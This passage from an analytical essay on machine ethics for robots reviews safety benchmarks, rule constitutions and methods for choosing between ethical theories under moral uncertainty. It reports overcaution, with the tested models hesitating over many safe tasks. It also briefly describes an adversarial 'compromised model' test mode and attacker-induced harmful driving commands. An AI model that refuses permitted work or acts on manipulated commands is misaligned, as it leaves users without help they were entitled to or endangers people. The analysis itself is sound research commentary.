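Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a large set of test questions called ASIMOV to find out how well models make such judgements. Dangerous scenes are rare in recorded robot data and risky to stage, so the team generated them:

1. Take a frame from a video of a robot or a person doing an everyday task.
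2. Have a vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, propose a change that makes the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot.
3. Have an image generator make the change.
4. Have the vision-language model write several contexts for the new picture, and instructions for each context with good, neutral or bad consequences. It also writes rules that would prevent the bad ones.
5. Ask people to vote on whether each instruction is undesirable.

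In one result, a child is watching a recycling robot sort rubbish, and the instruction is to ignore the child and go on crushing.

Another part of the benchmark comes from reports of 338,265 injuries treated in American hospitals in 2023. The model turned reports into short first-person stories, such as one about a school custodian who has just mopped a hallway and might leave without putting up a warning sign. The team made some questions harder by having a model add a fact that should reverse the answer. A third part consists of ethical dilemmas. The evaluation set has 2,273 possible actions, 1,140 of which have human labels. A model's *alignment rate* is the share of its verdicts that match the human labels.

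The team noticed that a model can often answer without looking at the picture, because some actions, such as swinging a chainsaw around, are unsafe in any room. They therefore wrote 159 more instructions by hand, such as "Place finger under this", that are safe or unsafe depending on what the picture shows.

### One rule before and after amendment

The constitutions come from the rules written in step 4, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". A program goes through a long list of these rules and keeps one only if the constitution does not already cover it and a model finds no ethical conflict.

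The program can then amend each rule. A model invents a situation in which obeying the rule would be wrong, amends the rule to handle it, and repeats until it finds no more such situations or reaches a set number of rounds. In Townsend and colleagues' work, lawyers, carers and users did much the same for the curtain rule, but here a model does all the work before any human review.

The team illustrates this with Asimov's First Law and a patient who needs life-saving surgery:

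| | The rule, in substance | The surgical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Never injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction | may refuse to operate, because an incision is an injury |
| After | The same, with an added "unless" clause that brings in minimising harm | may operate |

Hutler and colleagues also wanted an "unless" clause for surgery, but theirs was tied to the planned incision. The amendment's clause is much broader, because minimising harm could justify killing one person to save five. Nonmaleficence forbids that, so the amendment moves a ban on causing harm towards consequentialism. A reviewer might easily miss this because the surgery example makes the change look harmless.

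### How much the rules add

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro. In normal mode, the model answered the questions. In "adversary" mode, the team told it to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution strictly. This mode simulates a robot whose underlying model has been compromised.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode |
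|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The last constitution has the best average across the two modes, 84.3 per cent, against 58.6 per cent with no constitution. Most of that gain comes from adversary mode, where the comparison is uneven. Without a constitution, the team asked the model whether an instruction was undesirable, the judgement it had been told to reverse. With a constitution, they asked whether the instruction violated the text. The team acknowledges that this puts the model without a constitution at a disadvantage.

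In normal mode the gain is only 4.1 points. The constitution "Do no harm" scores 86.3 per cent, and nearly 300,000 characters of rules (roughly 50,000 words) improve on it by 1.4 points. Chance can easily shift a score based on 1,140 labels by a point, and the longest constitutions also benefited from the team picking the best of 339.

The result for "Do no harm" is evidence against ETHICAA. Given only those three general words, with no list of harms or exception clauses, the model agreed with people in about six cases out of seven. But it did almost as well with no rules, which suggests that most of its judgement comes from its training rather than the designers' rules. Changing the constitution might therefore have little effect on how the robot behaves.

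The 32 generated rules did worse than no constitution until the program amended them. Asimov's laws, however, did worse after amendment, which had changed the First Law to allow surgery.

The model also answered questions about live video. When a user proposed cutting whatever was on the chopping board, it correctly allowed this for a banana and objected for a hand. In another session it objected to cutting the banana, citing a rule that protected fragile items. The rule was reasonable and the model had recognised the banana, but it wrongly classed bananas as fragile. In a system with listed conditions, a designer would have decided beforehand which items counted as fragile.

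### Questions from science fiction

A companion benchmark, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), covers more serious decisions. A model recalled moments in 824 works, mostly science fiction, when a robot or AI made an important choice, and used them to generate 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. People labelled a test set of 264 answers to 51 questions.

The model matched the human labels 79.4 per cent of the time without a constitution and 95.8 per cent with the best one. In adversary mode, the figure rose from 23.3 to 92.3 per cent. The fictional machines' own choices matched only 21.2 per cent of the time, but they are a poor baseline because writers need their machines to cause trouble.

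The questions are also easy in that they describe the situation for the model. In the one based on *The Terminator*, the model is told that it is a defence network about to launch nuclear missiles at major cities, and asked what it should do. That is nearly everything the machine would have to find out about its situation. The benchmark therefore tests moral choice far more than situation assessment, although constitutions generated from it also did well on ASIMOV. One with 128 rules averaged 81.7 per cent across the two modes and was about a seventeenth as long as the top scorer.

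### From text to pictures and video

The second version of ASIMOV, by Jindal and colleagues, tests whether a model can find the hazard itself. In September 2025, the three best models recognised the likely injury in an average of 92.3 per cent of written scenarios. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 points lower on video than on text and GPT-5 scored 40 points lower, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell much less.

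Jindal and colleagues also gave models rules about a robot's body, such as a weight limit or a type of gripper, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. Even the best model broke the rules in more than a third of cases. In one example, the rule forbade touching anything hot from friction, and the picture showed a smoking climbing rope. A Google model wrote in its reasoning that the robot must avoid the glowing section, and then pointed to it. Its reasoning had interpreted the scene and the rule correctly, but it pointed to what the robot should avoid instead of what it could safely handle. After further training that included just 200 examples, the model avoided this mistake and broke fewer rules than any other model tested.

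Models have improved since then. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 1,092 tasks with a single picture and 540 with a sequence of two to eight pictures from a job in progress. In every task, the model can go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, it can also recover from a failure or call a human. It passes a task only if it picks the right response, identifies the actual risk and proposes something workable.

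| Model | Task | Right response | Passes all checks | Safe tasks it did not simply carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | picture | 72.6% | 56.1% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | sequence | 72.4% | 61.5% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | picture | 70.6% | 55.8% | 41.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | sequence | 72.6% | 57.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | picture | 65.8% | 40.8% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | sequence | 53.9% | 37.0% | 52.6% |

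Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest models in Jindal and colleagues' tests, so the gap between it and Claude Opus 5.5 represents about a year of progress. People are still better at choosing a response. When three experts labelled a sample of the tasks without seeing the reference answers, their majority vote matched those answers in 94.0 per cent of the picture tasks and 91.7 per cent of the sequences.

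The best models now err mostly on the side of caution. Claude Opus 5.5 never went ahead with a harmful request, and it went ahead in under 5 per cent of the cases that called for a refusal, a question, a precaution or human involvement. But it hesitated over nearly half of the safe picture tasks. An unnecessary precaution may do little harm, but constant questions would make a care robot tiresome to live with, like ETHICAA's chocolate alarm.

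A robot's computer may also have to run a smaller model, and the smaller models did much worse. RoboBrain2.0-7B, a model built for robots, went ahead with 83.5 per cent of the harmful requests in the sequences.

Cui and colleagues checked whether the models were using the pictures. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32.3 per cent of the picture tasks with the text alone, against 50.3 per cent with both, so many of the tasks can be passed from the wording. On the sequences, which are a better test, the same model's score fell from 57.4 to 22.2 per cent without the pictures, and to 44.4 per cent when the earlier pictures were in the wrong order. It was evidently following what had happened, which is a large part of what ETHICAA meant by assessing a situation.

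### Being asked and noticing

In all these tests, the model answers a question. "Is this instruction undesirable?" suggests that it might be, and so does a list of six responses of which only one is simply to go ahead. A robot putting away dishes gets no such cue when a toddler picks up a pill behind it. It has to be looking, realise something is wrong, interrupt its task and act in time. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the company's robot models as identifying risks in their surroundings and in videos "they are told to watch".

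False positives are a much bigger problem when a robot must keep watching for danger. A home robot that checks every 10 seconds during a 12-hour day makes 4,320 checks, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about 43 interruptions a day. The models in Cui and colleagues' tests hesitated over far more than 1 per cent of safe tasks. A robot could reduce the interruptions by requiring several alarms in a row before interrupting.

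Google's newest robot models come closer to monitoring a scene without being prompted. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a model that follows continuous video while it directs a robot's movements. The model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed the work once the area was clear. This is monitoring during a task, but a nearby person is one of the easiest conditions to detect, and developers knew in advance that it mattered.

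The same model identified when a key event occurred in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. It was much less reliable at judging how far a task had progressed, choosing the correct stage out of five 57.4 per cent of the time. A robot that misjudges progress may also misjudge whether it is safe to stop. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

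A model may have the information it needs and still not act on it. In *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), a language model planned work for a team of robots. When the researchers gave it a register of what the robots could do, the share of its steps that used real skills rose from 51 to 96 per cent. But it still sent 23 per cent of the faulty steps to the robots and blocked none of eight planted faults. The researchers then added a separate check that could stop a step, which blocked all eight faults without stopping anything it should have allowed. Eight faults are too few to establish a rate, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance.

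*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested, mostly through text, how four language models directed a humanoid robot working beside people. How safely the models behaved depended mainly on their model family. All five safety rules in the test used numerical thresholds, and the researchers left rules such as "do not hand the tool blade-first" for later. A designer would most want a constitution for rules of that kind, because no single measurement shows whether the robot is obeying them.

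### A person and a planner in between

A designer can also use a language model to write the rules but not to apply them. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a prototype that divides the work between a language model, a person and a *planner*, which is a conventional program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal.

The user describes the starting situation, the possible actions and the goal, and chooses principles such as privacy or beneficence. The model drafts rules for that situation and explains each one. The user can change, delete or add rules, and then weights each ethical feature in them, such as dishonesty, from 1 to 5. The model translates the result into planning code, which the user checks. The planner penalizes ethical violations when it produces a plan, and the system displays this plan beside the one the planner would have made without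 the rules.

In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a self-driving car could take an unauthorised shortcut. Beneficence may favour the shortcut if a passenger urgently needs a hospital, but not on a leisure trip. The model can draft a rule covering both cases in seconds, and anyone who wants to dispute the weights can see them. The Onera team had to put similar judgements into its drone model by hand.

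In an earlier evaluation of the method, the model's rules had an average similarity of 0.82 to reference rules, and it generated code successfully 82.2 per cent of the time. Zhong and colleagues call these results promising but not exceptional. Similarity is also a weak measure of whether a rule is right, because "share the data if the patient agrees" and "share the data unless the patient agrees" differ by one word and require opposite actions. The person's review is supposed to catch such errors, but it requires some knowledge of planning code, which Zhong and colleagues admit their intended users are unlikely to have.

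Principles2Plan does no situation assessment. The user states that the passenger is ill, whereas a car on the road would have to determine this itself.

### When one model reads both the scene and the rule

If a care robot's rules are formally checked, engineers can prove that it obeys them given its readings, and can test the readings separately. If the robot ignores a man on the floor, its log may show "responsive: yes", and the engineers can compare that entry with the video.

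A model that applies a constitution to a picture produces a verdict, often with a reason. Suppose the picture shows a man with blood on his head, and the model decides not to call for help because he is "resting". It may have missed the blood, or it may have seen the blood and taken the rule about injured people to cover only serious wounds. The stated reason fits both explanations. The same model also generated that reason, so it may not show what led to the verdict.

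It is also hard to tell whether the written rule had any effect. In one test, Sermanet and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro check seven harmful driving commands like those attackers had tricked other models into producing. Under a constitution called "No Rules", the model still judged that one of the seven broke the rules. It was probably applying its own standard of what is acceptable. That did no damage here, but a designer who had deliberately permitted an action could not be sure that the robot would allow it.

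With several of the other constitutions in this test, the model caught all seven commands. It also caught them all with no constitution when it had to reason step by step and its instructions included a reminder that the scene was real. These results support the team's proposal for a separate "safety brain" that checks every command before the robot carries it out. But a checker that rejected everything would also have scored 100 per cent, and a second model helps little if it misses the same problems as the first.

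Conflicts between rules are also hard to exclude. A constitution of 128 rules contains 8,128 pairs that could conflict. A solver can search formal rules for conflicts because each condition has a fixed meaning, but the meaning of a word like "fragile" in a constitution depends on how the model interprets it at the time. Sermanet and colleagues leave detecting such conflicts to future work.

Adding a formal checker solves only part of the problem. In *SLoSa* (2026), a vision-language model translates pictures of toy blocks and safety rules written in ordinary language into a formal planning problem. A separate program then verifies that a robot arm's plan satisfies the translated rules. If the model overlooks a block or mistranslates "never" as "not at first", the program will verify a plan for the wrong problem.

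Designers could regain some ability to check by having the model write down the facts before it sees any rule. People could then compare those facts with the picture, and a second step could apply the constitution to the written facts alone. Dennis and Fisher recommended a similar separation. But a model that does not know the rules may leave out an important detail, such as whether the man on the floor has answered. To prevent that, the designers would have to tell it which facts to record, so they would again be listing at least the most important conditions themselves.

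## When ethical theories disagree: ways for a machine to choose

Designers have to choose which ethical theory a robot's rules should follow, whether they write those rules as formulas or in plain English. In Onera's drone example, different theories led to opposite verdicts on the same facts. Belloni and colleagues wrote that no ethical principle is better than the others, which makes the choice look arbitrary. Their claim could mean three things, and a designer should respond differently to each.

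### Three meanings of "none is better"

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, observe that neither philosophers nor the public agree on which ethical theory is correct, and that attempts to merge the theories into one are also controversial. One theory could still be right, but the disagreement gives a designer reason to be less certain and to look for tasks where the theories recommend the same action for different reasons. Anderson and Anderson expect ethicists to reach a consensus in many of the areas where autonomous systems are likely to work. But the ethicists in their test disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment, and ETHICAA's diabetic patient who wants sweets is a similar case.

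Disagreement between ethical theories may also mean that nobody can show one to be superior. A designer then cannot prove to a patient that the robot follows the right theory. The designer needs either a way for the robot to act under uncertainty or a procedure that people with different theories could accept.

Finally, it may mean that all principles are equally good, which is hard to believe because "obey whoever shouts loudest" is also a principle. If it were true, designers could pick a principle by tossing a coin and would have no reason to combine theories or consult anyone. ETHICAA leaned slightly this way on its project page, where it followed the philosopher Gilles Deleuze in calling morality a set of binding rules and ethics a set of "optional rules". But the team also wanted machines to weigh the arguments and values at stake in each conflict, which would be pointless if all principles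 were equally good.

Hooker and Kim pointed out that not choosing is itself a choice, so keeping machines out of disputed decisions does not avoid the problem. It would also deprive people of the machines' benefits, such as fewer traffic accidents, according to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines.

### Ranking the principles in advance

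The simplest method is a fixed ranking of principles. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate it with an old objection to Kant. A man is hiding in your house from a murderer, who asks you where the man is and threatens to kill you if you don't cooperate. You can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. The table shows which actions satisfy each of three principles, with the highest-ranked principle on the left.

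| Action | Satisfy double effect | Break no moral rule | Serve some moral rule or desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | yes | no | yes |
| Lie | no | no | yes |
| Refuse to answer | yes | yes | yes |

The program chooses to refuse, but refusing satisfies all three principles, so the program would choose it under any ranking. If refusing were impossible, the program would choose telling the truth over lying under any ranking too, and would send the murderer to his victim. The fault is in the table, which lists telling the truth as satisfying double effect even though a man will probably die as a result.

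The ranking matters more in Cointe and colleagues' other example, a simulated Robin Hood with six ranked principles. No action satisfies the first principle, and only giving to Paul, who is poor, satisfies the second, so Robin Hood does that. If he had ranked the third principle above the second, he could have stolen from Prince John or courted Marian instead.

Robin Hood also judges his friend Little John unethical for giving money to Peter. When the researchers replace Robin Hood's beliefs with Little John's, that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, the gift is acceptable under the same principles. Two machines with identical ethical principles can therefore judge each other unethical because they hold different beliefs about the facts. The researchers entered these beliefs by hand because they had not implemented the model's situation assessment.

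In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) measured the losses a ranking can cause. They simulated a rescue vehicle on 1,000 random maps, each with hazard zones and five victims whom the vehicle had to reach before a deadline. A user assigned the vehicle one of the victims. The table shows how often each of four versions of its software rescued that person.

| Software | Crossing a hazard takes extra time | Crossing takes no extra time |
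|---|---|---|
| Obeys the order and ignores hazards | 72.6% | 100% |
| Obeys the order but never enters a hazard zone | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Avoids hazards and picks up other victims when this raises its score | not given | 50.7% |
| The same, but only if it can still reach the assigned victim | 81.2% | 81.1% |

Avoiding hazards helped the assigned victim when the hazards slowed the vehicle. When they did not, about 19 in every 100 assigned victims died because the ban on hazard zones took priority over the rescue.

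The last version also rescued more people in total than the third, averaging 1.54 against 1.36 when crossing took no extra time. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues attribute this to the last version's commitment to the assigned victim. But the third version scored only the next pick-up and did not count anyone who would die later because of the detour. A consequentialist program that planned the whole mission might have done as well without any duty to keep commitments.

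### Reporting the patient's sweets

*Moral uncertainty* is uncertainty about which ethical theory is right, rather than about the facts. A designer can express it by giving each theory a *credence*, a degree of confidence from 0 to 1, so that the credences add up to 1.

Suppose the designer of the diabetes monitor has a credence of 0.7 in a theory based on welfare and 0.3 in one based on autonomy. The patient wants sweets for once and asks the monitor not to tell the doctor. On an invented scale, telling the doctor scores +2 on welfare and −3 on autonomy, and staying silent scores 0 on both.

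The designer could have the monitor follow the most credible theory, which means reporting. This rule is simple, but it ignores the other theory however much is at stake. It can also lead to an action that the designer thinks is probably wrong. If three theories had credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and only the first favoured reporting, the monitor would report although the designer was 60 per cent confident that it should not.

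Another method is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. The monitor multiplies each theory's score for an action by the credence in that theory, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. If c(t) is the credence in theory t and t(a) is its score for action a, the expected choiceworthiness of a is the sum of c(t) × t(a) over all theories. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, call this the standard approach in the literature on moral uncertainty, to which the philosopher William MacAskill has contributed much.

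For reporting, this is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−3) = 0.5. Silence gets 0, so the monitor reports.

Now suppose a colleague scores autonomy on a scale with twice as many points. Reporting scores −6 instead of −3, and silence still scores 0. The total for reporting is now 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−6) = −0.4, so the monitor stays silent.

Doubling the autonomy theory's scores changes nothing about the patient, the sweets or the theory's preferences, but it can change what the monitor does. Inches and centimetres have a known conversion rate, but nobody knows how many points of welfare equal one point of autonomy. Ecoffet and Lehman compare combining such scores to adding up "utils" and "micro-utils" without converting them. On the original scale, the monitor reports if the credence in the welfare theory is above 0.6. On the doubled scale, it has to be above 0.75. The designer set it at 0.7, so the monitor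 reports only on the original scale.

The same weakness lets an improbable theory determine the choice. If a designer has a credence of 0.01 in a theory that scores any breach of confidence at −1,000, that theory contributes −10 to the total for reporting, which far outweighs the other two theories' combined contribution. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*.

A more cautious rule, *maximin*, is to choose the action whose worst score is least bad. It is one of five ways of handling moral uncertainty that a prompt in *MET* (2026) gives a language model. Here it selects silence on either scale, because the worst score for silence is 0. But it does not use credences, so a theory that the designer thinks is almost certainly wrong can still rule out an action.

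### Giving the theories a vote

Ecoffet and Lehman tried to remove the scale problem by giving each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the size of its scores. They tested two voting methods in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem.

In *Nash voting*, a separate learning program represents each theory. Each program gets the same budget of votes for a series of decisions, and the machine weights the votes by its credence in the theory. With only one decision, each program used all its votes on the action it ranked highest, so the theory with the higher credence won no matter how many lives were at stake. With two decisions, the programs sometimes saved votes for the second, and the number of lives began to affect the outcome.

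Nash voting also failed to find a compromise in one test, where the agent could push a man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people or do nothing. Pushing was best under utilitarianism and worst under the duty-based theory, and doing nothing was the reverse. Diverting the trolley was a reasonable middle course, but the agent almost never chose it.

*Variance voting* does find such compromises. It divides each theory's scores by how widely they typically spread across the situations the machine meets. With two options, it divides by the typical (root mean square) gap between the two options' scores.

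Suppose that half of the diabetic patient's lapses are small treats, for which reporting scores +2 on welfare, and half are dangerous binges, for which it scores +10. The typical gap on welfare is √((2² + 10²) / 2), or about 7.2. Reporting always scores −3 on autonomy, so the gap there is 3. The totals for reporting, compared with silence, are:

- small treat: 0.7 × 2 / 7.2 − 0.3 × 3 / 3 ≈ −0.11, so the monitor stays silent
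- dangerous binge: 0.7 × 10 / 7.2 − 0.3 × 3 / 3 ≈ +0.67, so the monitor reports

These are sensible verdicts, and doubling the autonomy scale does not change them, because the score and the gap both double.

However, they depend on how common binges are. If only 1 lapse in 100 is a binge, the typical gap on welfare falls to about 2.2 and the total for reporting a small treat rises to about +0.33, so the monitor now reports it. A patient who hardly ever binges would therefore get less privacy than one who often does. The designer also has to estimate how often binges occur, and a wrong estimate can reverse the verdict even if the monitor assesses tonight's treat correctly.

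Ecoffet and Lehman found a related fault when they gave the agent an extra "doomsday" action that harms a huge number of people. Neither theory would ever favour this action, but adding it often changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. It widened the spread of the utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one death and several had hardly any effect on the choice.

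No voting method can avoid every such fault. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a method without a random element must let a single voter decide everything if it never picks an option that every voter ranks below another and never changes its choice because of an irrelevant extra option. Ecoffet and Lehman think the best method may depend on the theories and the task. They also suggest asking people what a machine should do in many cases and working out a common scale from the answers. A designer could defend that scale more easily than an arbitrary number because it would reflect those people's judgement.

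### When the situation selects the theory

A designer might use different theories, or different credences, in different situations. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues built a system that does this for a simulated smart home in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021). Each set of ethical settings has a *guard*, a condition such as "it is night" or "there is a fire", and the system applies the settings when their guard is true. At night, for example, being able to see loses its value and waking the residents becomes bad.

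The team tried the system with two theories. The utilitarian version turned on the games console to quiet noisy children whenever a parent wanted to watch television or wrap presents. The Kantian version, which forbids using people merely as a means, turned it on only when the parent wanted to wrap presents, because the children would benefit from them. Since the Kantian test can only rule out actions, the team used the utilitarian program to choose among those that remained.

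Dennis and colleagues proved that both versions try to evacuate the house whenever the system believes there is a fire. But the system assumes a condition is false unless it has perceived it, so if the smoke detector fails, the system keeps its ordinary settings. The team notes that current systems have limited ability to analyse context, and assumes that something outside the ethical program has already detected the relevant facts.

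Szabo and Modgil adjust the credences instead of switching settings. They imagine a firefighting robot, FROBO, in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade continues. Utilitarianism, with a credence of 0.6, favours saving the insulin, while a rule about helping people in immediate danger, with a credence of 0.4, favours saving the patient.

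FROBO has little time or computing power to predict how long the blockade will last. Szabo and Modgil therefore give utilitarianism a reliability score of 0.1 for the insulin room only. One of their methods multiplies each credence by its reliability score and rescales the results to add up to 1:

- utilitarianism: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, which becomes 0.13
- the rule: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which becomes 0.87

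Another method takes the smaller of the credence and the reliability score. For the insulin room, this gives credences of 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling, so the expected choiceworthiness is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. The credences for the patient's room stay at 0.6 and 0.4, which gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so FROBO saves the patient.

But FROBO would have saved the patient without any adjustment, by 1.2 to 0.6. If the rule had given the patient a score of 1 instead of 3, the patient would have lost by 0.4 to 0.6 without the adjustment and won by 0.4 to 0.2 with it.

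Because the credences can differ from one action to another, the method can also choose an action that every theory ranks lower. In Szabo and Modgil's example, two theories both score the insulin room above the patient's room, one by 1 to 0 and the other by 4 to 3. After the adjustment, however, the patient's room scores 2.61 and the insulin room 2.2, so FROBO saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that the reversal is not necessarily a defect.

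It looks more like the scale problem again, because an arbitrary choice of zero point produced the reversal. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores makes them 1 and 0, which represents the same preference, but the insulin then wins by 1 to 0.

A utilitarian could also object that FROBO is unsure about the blockade, not about utilitarianism. If the blockade may end soon, saving the insulin has a smaller expected benefit, and the robot can include that in its prediction without trusting the theory any less. Szabo and Modgil's approach makes more sense when a robot cannot tell how wrong its prediction might be. But such a robot can hardly tell which reliability score to use either, and in the example the researchers chose the score of 0.1 themselves.

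A robot that selects a theory by context must therefore assess the situation before it can apply the theory. Szabo and Modgil suggest, for instance, that a robot should rely less on its rules in unforeseen situations. They describe a rescue robot that sees someone cutting into a victim's throat. If this is an emergency tracheostomy to help the victim breathe, the robot should not apply its rule against letting humans come to harm. But it must first recognise the operation, and if it can, an ordinary exception clause might be enough.

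The diabetes monitor has the same difficulty. Its designer could raise the credence in welfare to 0.9 in a medical emergency and lower it to 0.3 at other times. On the original scale, reporting would then score +1.5 in an emergency and −1.5 otherwise. Before choosing credences, the monitor would have to determine whether the sweets were dangerous, which is also the main fact it needs to apply the welfare theory. If it got this wrong, it would use the wrong credences as well as the wrong score.

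### Alice, Bob and the service robot

A designer can ask users for their priorities instead of choosing a theory. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes software for a robot that gets a new request while already helping someone. In the paper's example, the robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when an elderly man, Bob, asks for help reaching a pharmacy.

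Each user has rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly the robot should favour people with certain needs:

| Give precedence to people who | Alice's rating | Bob's rating |
|---|---|---|
| have a small child with them | 4 | 5 |
| are elderly | 2 | 4 |
| are disabled | 2 | 3 |
| are in a hurry | 3 | 3 |
| have a health condition | 5 | 3 |
| are anxious in crowds | 3 | 1 |

The robot negotiates with itself on the users' behalf. It starts with the person who interrupted and reveals one of that person's needs at a time:

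1. It offers Bob's age as a reason to help him first. By Alice's ratings, his age is worth 2, and her own needs are worth 4 + 3 = 7, so it rejects the offer for her.
2. It offers Alice's child as a reason to continue with her. By Bob's ratings, the child is worth 5 and his age 4, so it accepts for him.

The robot takes Alice to the bathroom. If it finds no agreement, it falls back on a default such as first come, first served.

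This procedure avoids comparing one person's scale with another's, because each comparison uses only one person's ratings. If Bob doubled all his ratings, the result would be the same. But it treats ratings as quantities the robot can add up. By Alice's ratings, someone who is elderly, disabled and anxious in crowds scores 7 and outranks someone with a health condition, who scores 5, even though she gave health the highest rating.

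Reichert and colleagues created 10 fictional users and ran all 45 possible pairs twice, with each person in a pair interrupting once. In all 90 cases, the software's result matched the one they had worked out by hand. The software was fast enough for a shopping mall, taking between 1 and 1.6 seconds, about a second of which was start-up time.

The perfect score shows that the software follows its procedure, but not that real people would find the results fair, because the team derived the expected answers from the same invented ratings. The result can also depend on who interrupts. If Alice thinks elderly people should go first and Bob thinks parents should, the robot accepts whichever offer it makes first, so it serves the person who interrupted. The team reports that the order never mattered, so the 10 users evidently included no such pair.

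A selfish user could rate their own needs at 5 and everyone else's at 1. The robot would then almost never accept another person's offer on that user's behalf. Reichert and colleagues assume that users cooperate and would check some claims of urgency, for example by scanning a boarding pass. The robot would infer other needs from its sensors and could mistake a tired person for an elderly one.

### Leaving the choice to law or to the people affected

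In Reichert and colleagues' design, the robot obeys the law first and applies users' preferences only where the law allows. A good argument for this order is that people can read a law, challenge it in court and vote to change it, whereas few will ever see the credences in a robot's software.

But law leaves many of these choices open. A legislature is unlikely to say whether a robot should take a parent to a bathroom before it takes an elderly man to a pharmacy. Laws also differ between places, as the school bus rules in Texas and Georgia do. And a robot still has to detect the conditions that a law depends on.

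Consulting the people affected can fill some of these gaps. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest surveying stakeholders to set the credences. If 70 per cent of them favoured welfare, though, a monitor that followed the most popular theory would override the other 30 per cent whenever the two theories conflicted. Such surveys also tend to use simplified scenarios, as Szabo and Modgil point out, so the answers may not fit the situations a robot meets.

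Somebody also has to choose whom to ask. Dennis and colleagues ask who gets left out, and when society's values should take precedence over an individual's. Reichert and colleagues' robot takes ratings only from registered customers, so an unregistered passer-by has no say in its decisions. Its designers also choose which needs the users can rate. The team acknowledges that designers may build in their own values without noticing, and recommends involving ethicists or groups of users.

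The diabetes monitor is an easier case, because the patient and doctor can talk before anyone switches it on. They might agree that it will report only when the patient's blood sugar passes a certain level. Neither has to accept the other's ethical theory, and the monitor can measure whether the level has been passed.

The agreement may fail the first time the patient wants an exception. In ETHICAA's example, the patient asks for sweets "for once". If the sweets would take their blood sugar over the agreed level, the monitor has to follow either what the patient wants now or what they wanted when they made the agreement. The patient could plan for this by including a few unreported treats a month in the agreement, but the monitor would then have to count them correctly.

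## Are general rules at fault, or the machine's reading of the situation?

The rule that a patient and doctor set for a diabetes monitor can fail in two ways. The rule may require the wrong thing in a case they did not foresee, or the monitor may misapply a good rule because it miscounts the treats. ETHICAA's sentence "General rules fail to assess a situation" conflates the two.

A careful person can test which is at fault by following the rule to the letter, using a complete and accurate description of the situation. If the result is still wrong, the rule is at fault. If the person gets it right where the robot did not, the robot probably misread the situation. By this test, the care robot's original fall rule was at fault in the case of the unconscious person, whereas a robot that fails to notice a fall has misread the situation.

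Several philosophers have argued that rules would fall short even with perfect perception.

### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether roller skates or a child's electric toy car are. Hart called this feature of general words *open texture*. He said it arises because rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Whoever banned vehicles wanted a quiet, safe park, but may never have considered whether to give up some quiet for a child's fun. A robot guarding the gate could identify the toy car correctly and still be unable to determine whether to let it in.

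Szabo and Modgil use the same ban to raise a different problem. An ambulance arriving to collect an injured person is certainly a vehicle, so the ban's wording clearly covers it, but keeping it out would defeat the ban's purpose of protecting people on foot.

Designers have to decide whether the rule covers the toy car and add an exception for the ambulance. They can do this for any case they think of, but Hart's argument implies that they will never think of every case. How much this matters depends on where the gate is. At a small park, twenty exceptions might cover nearly everything that arrives in ten years.

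### Judgement without further rules

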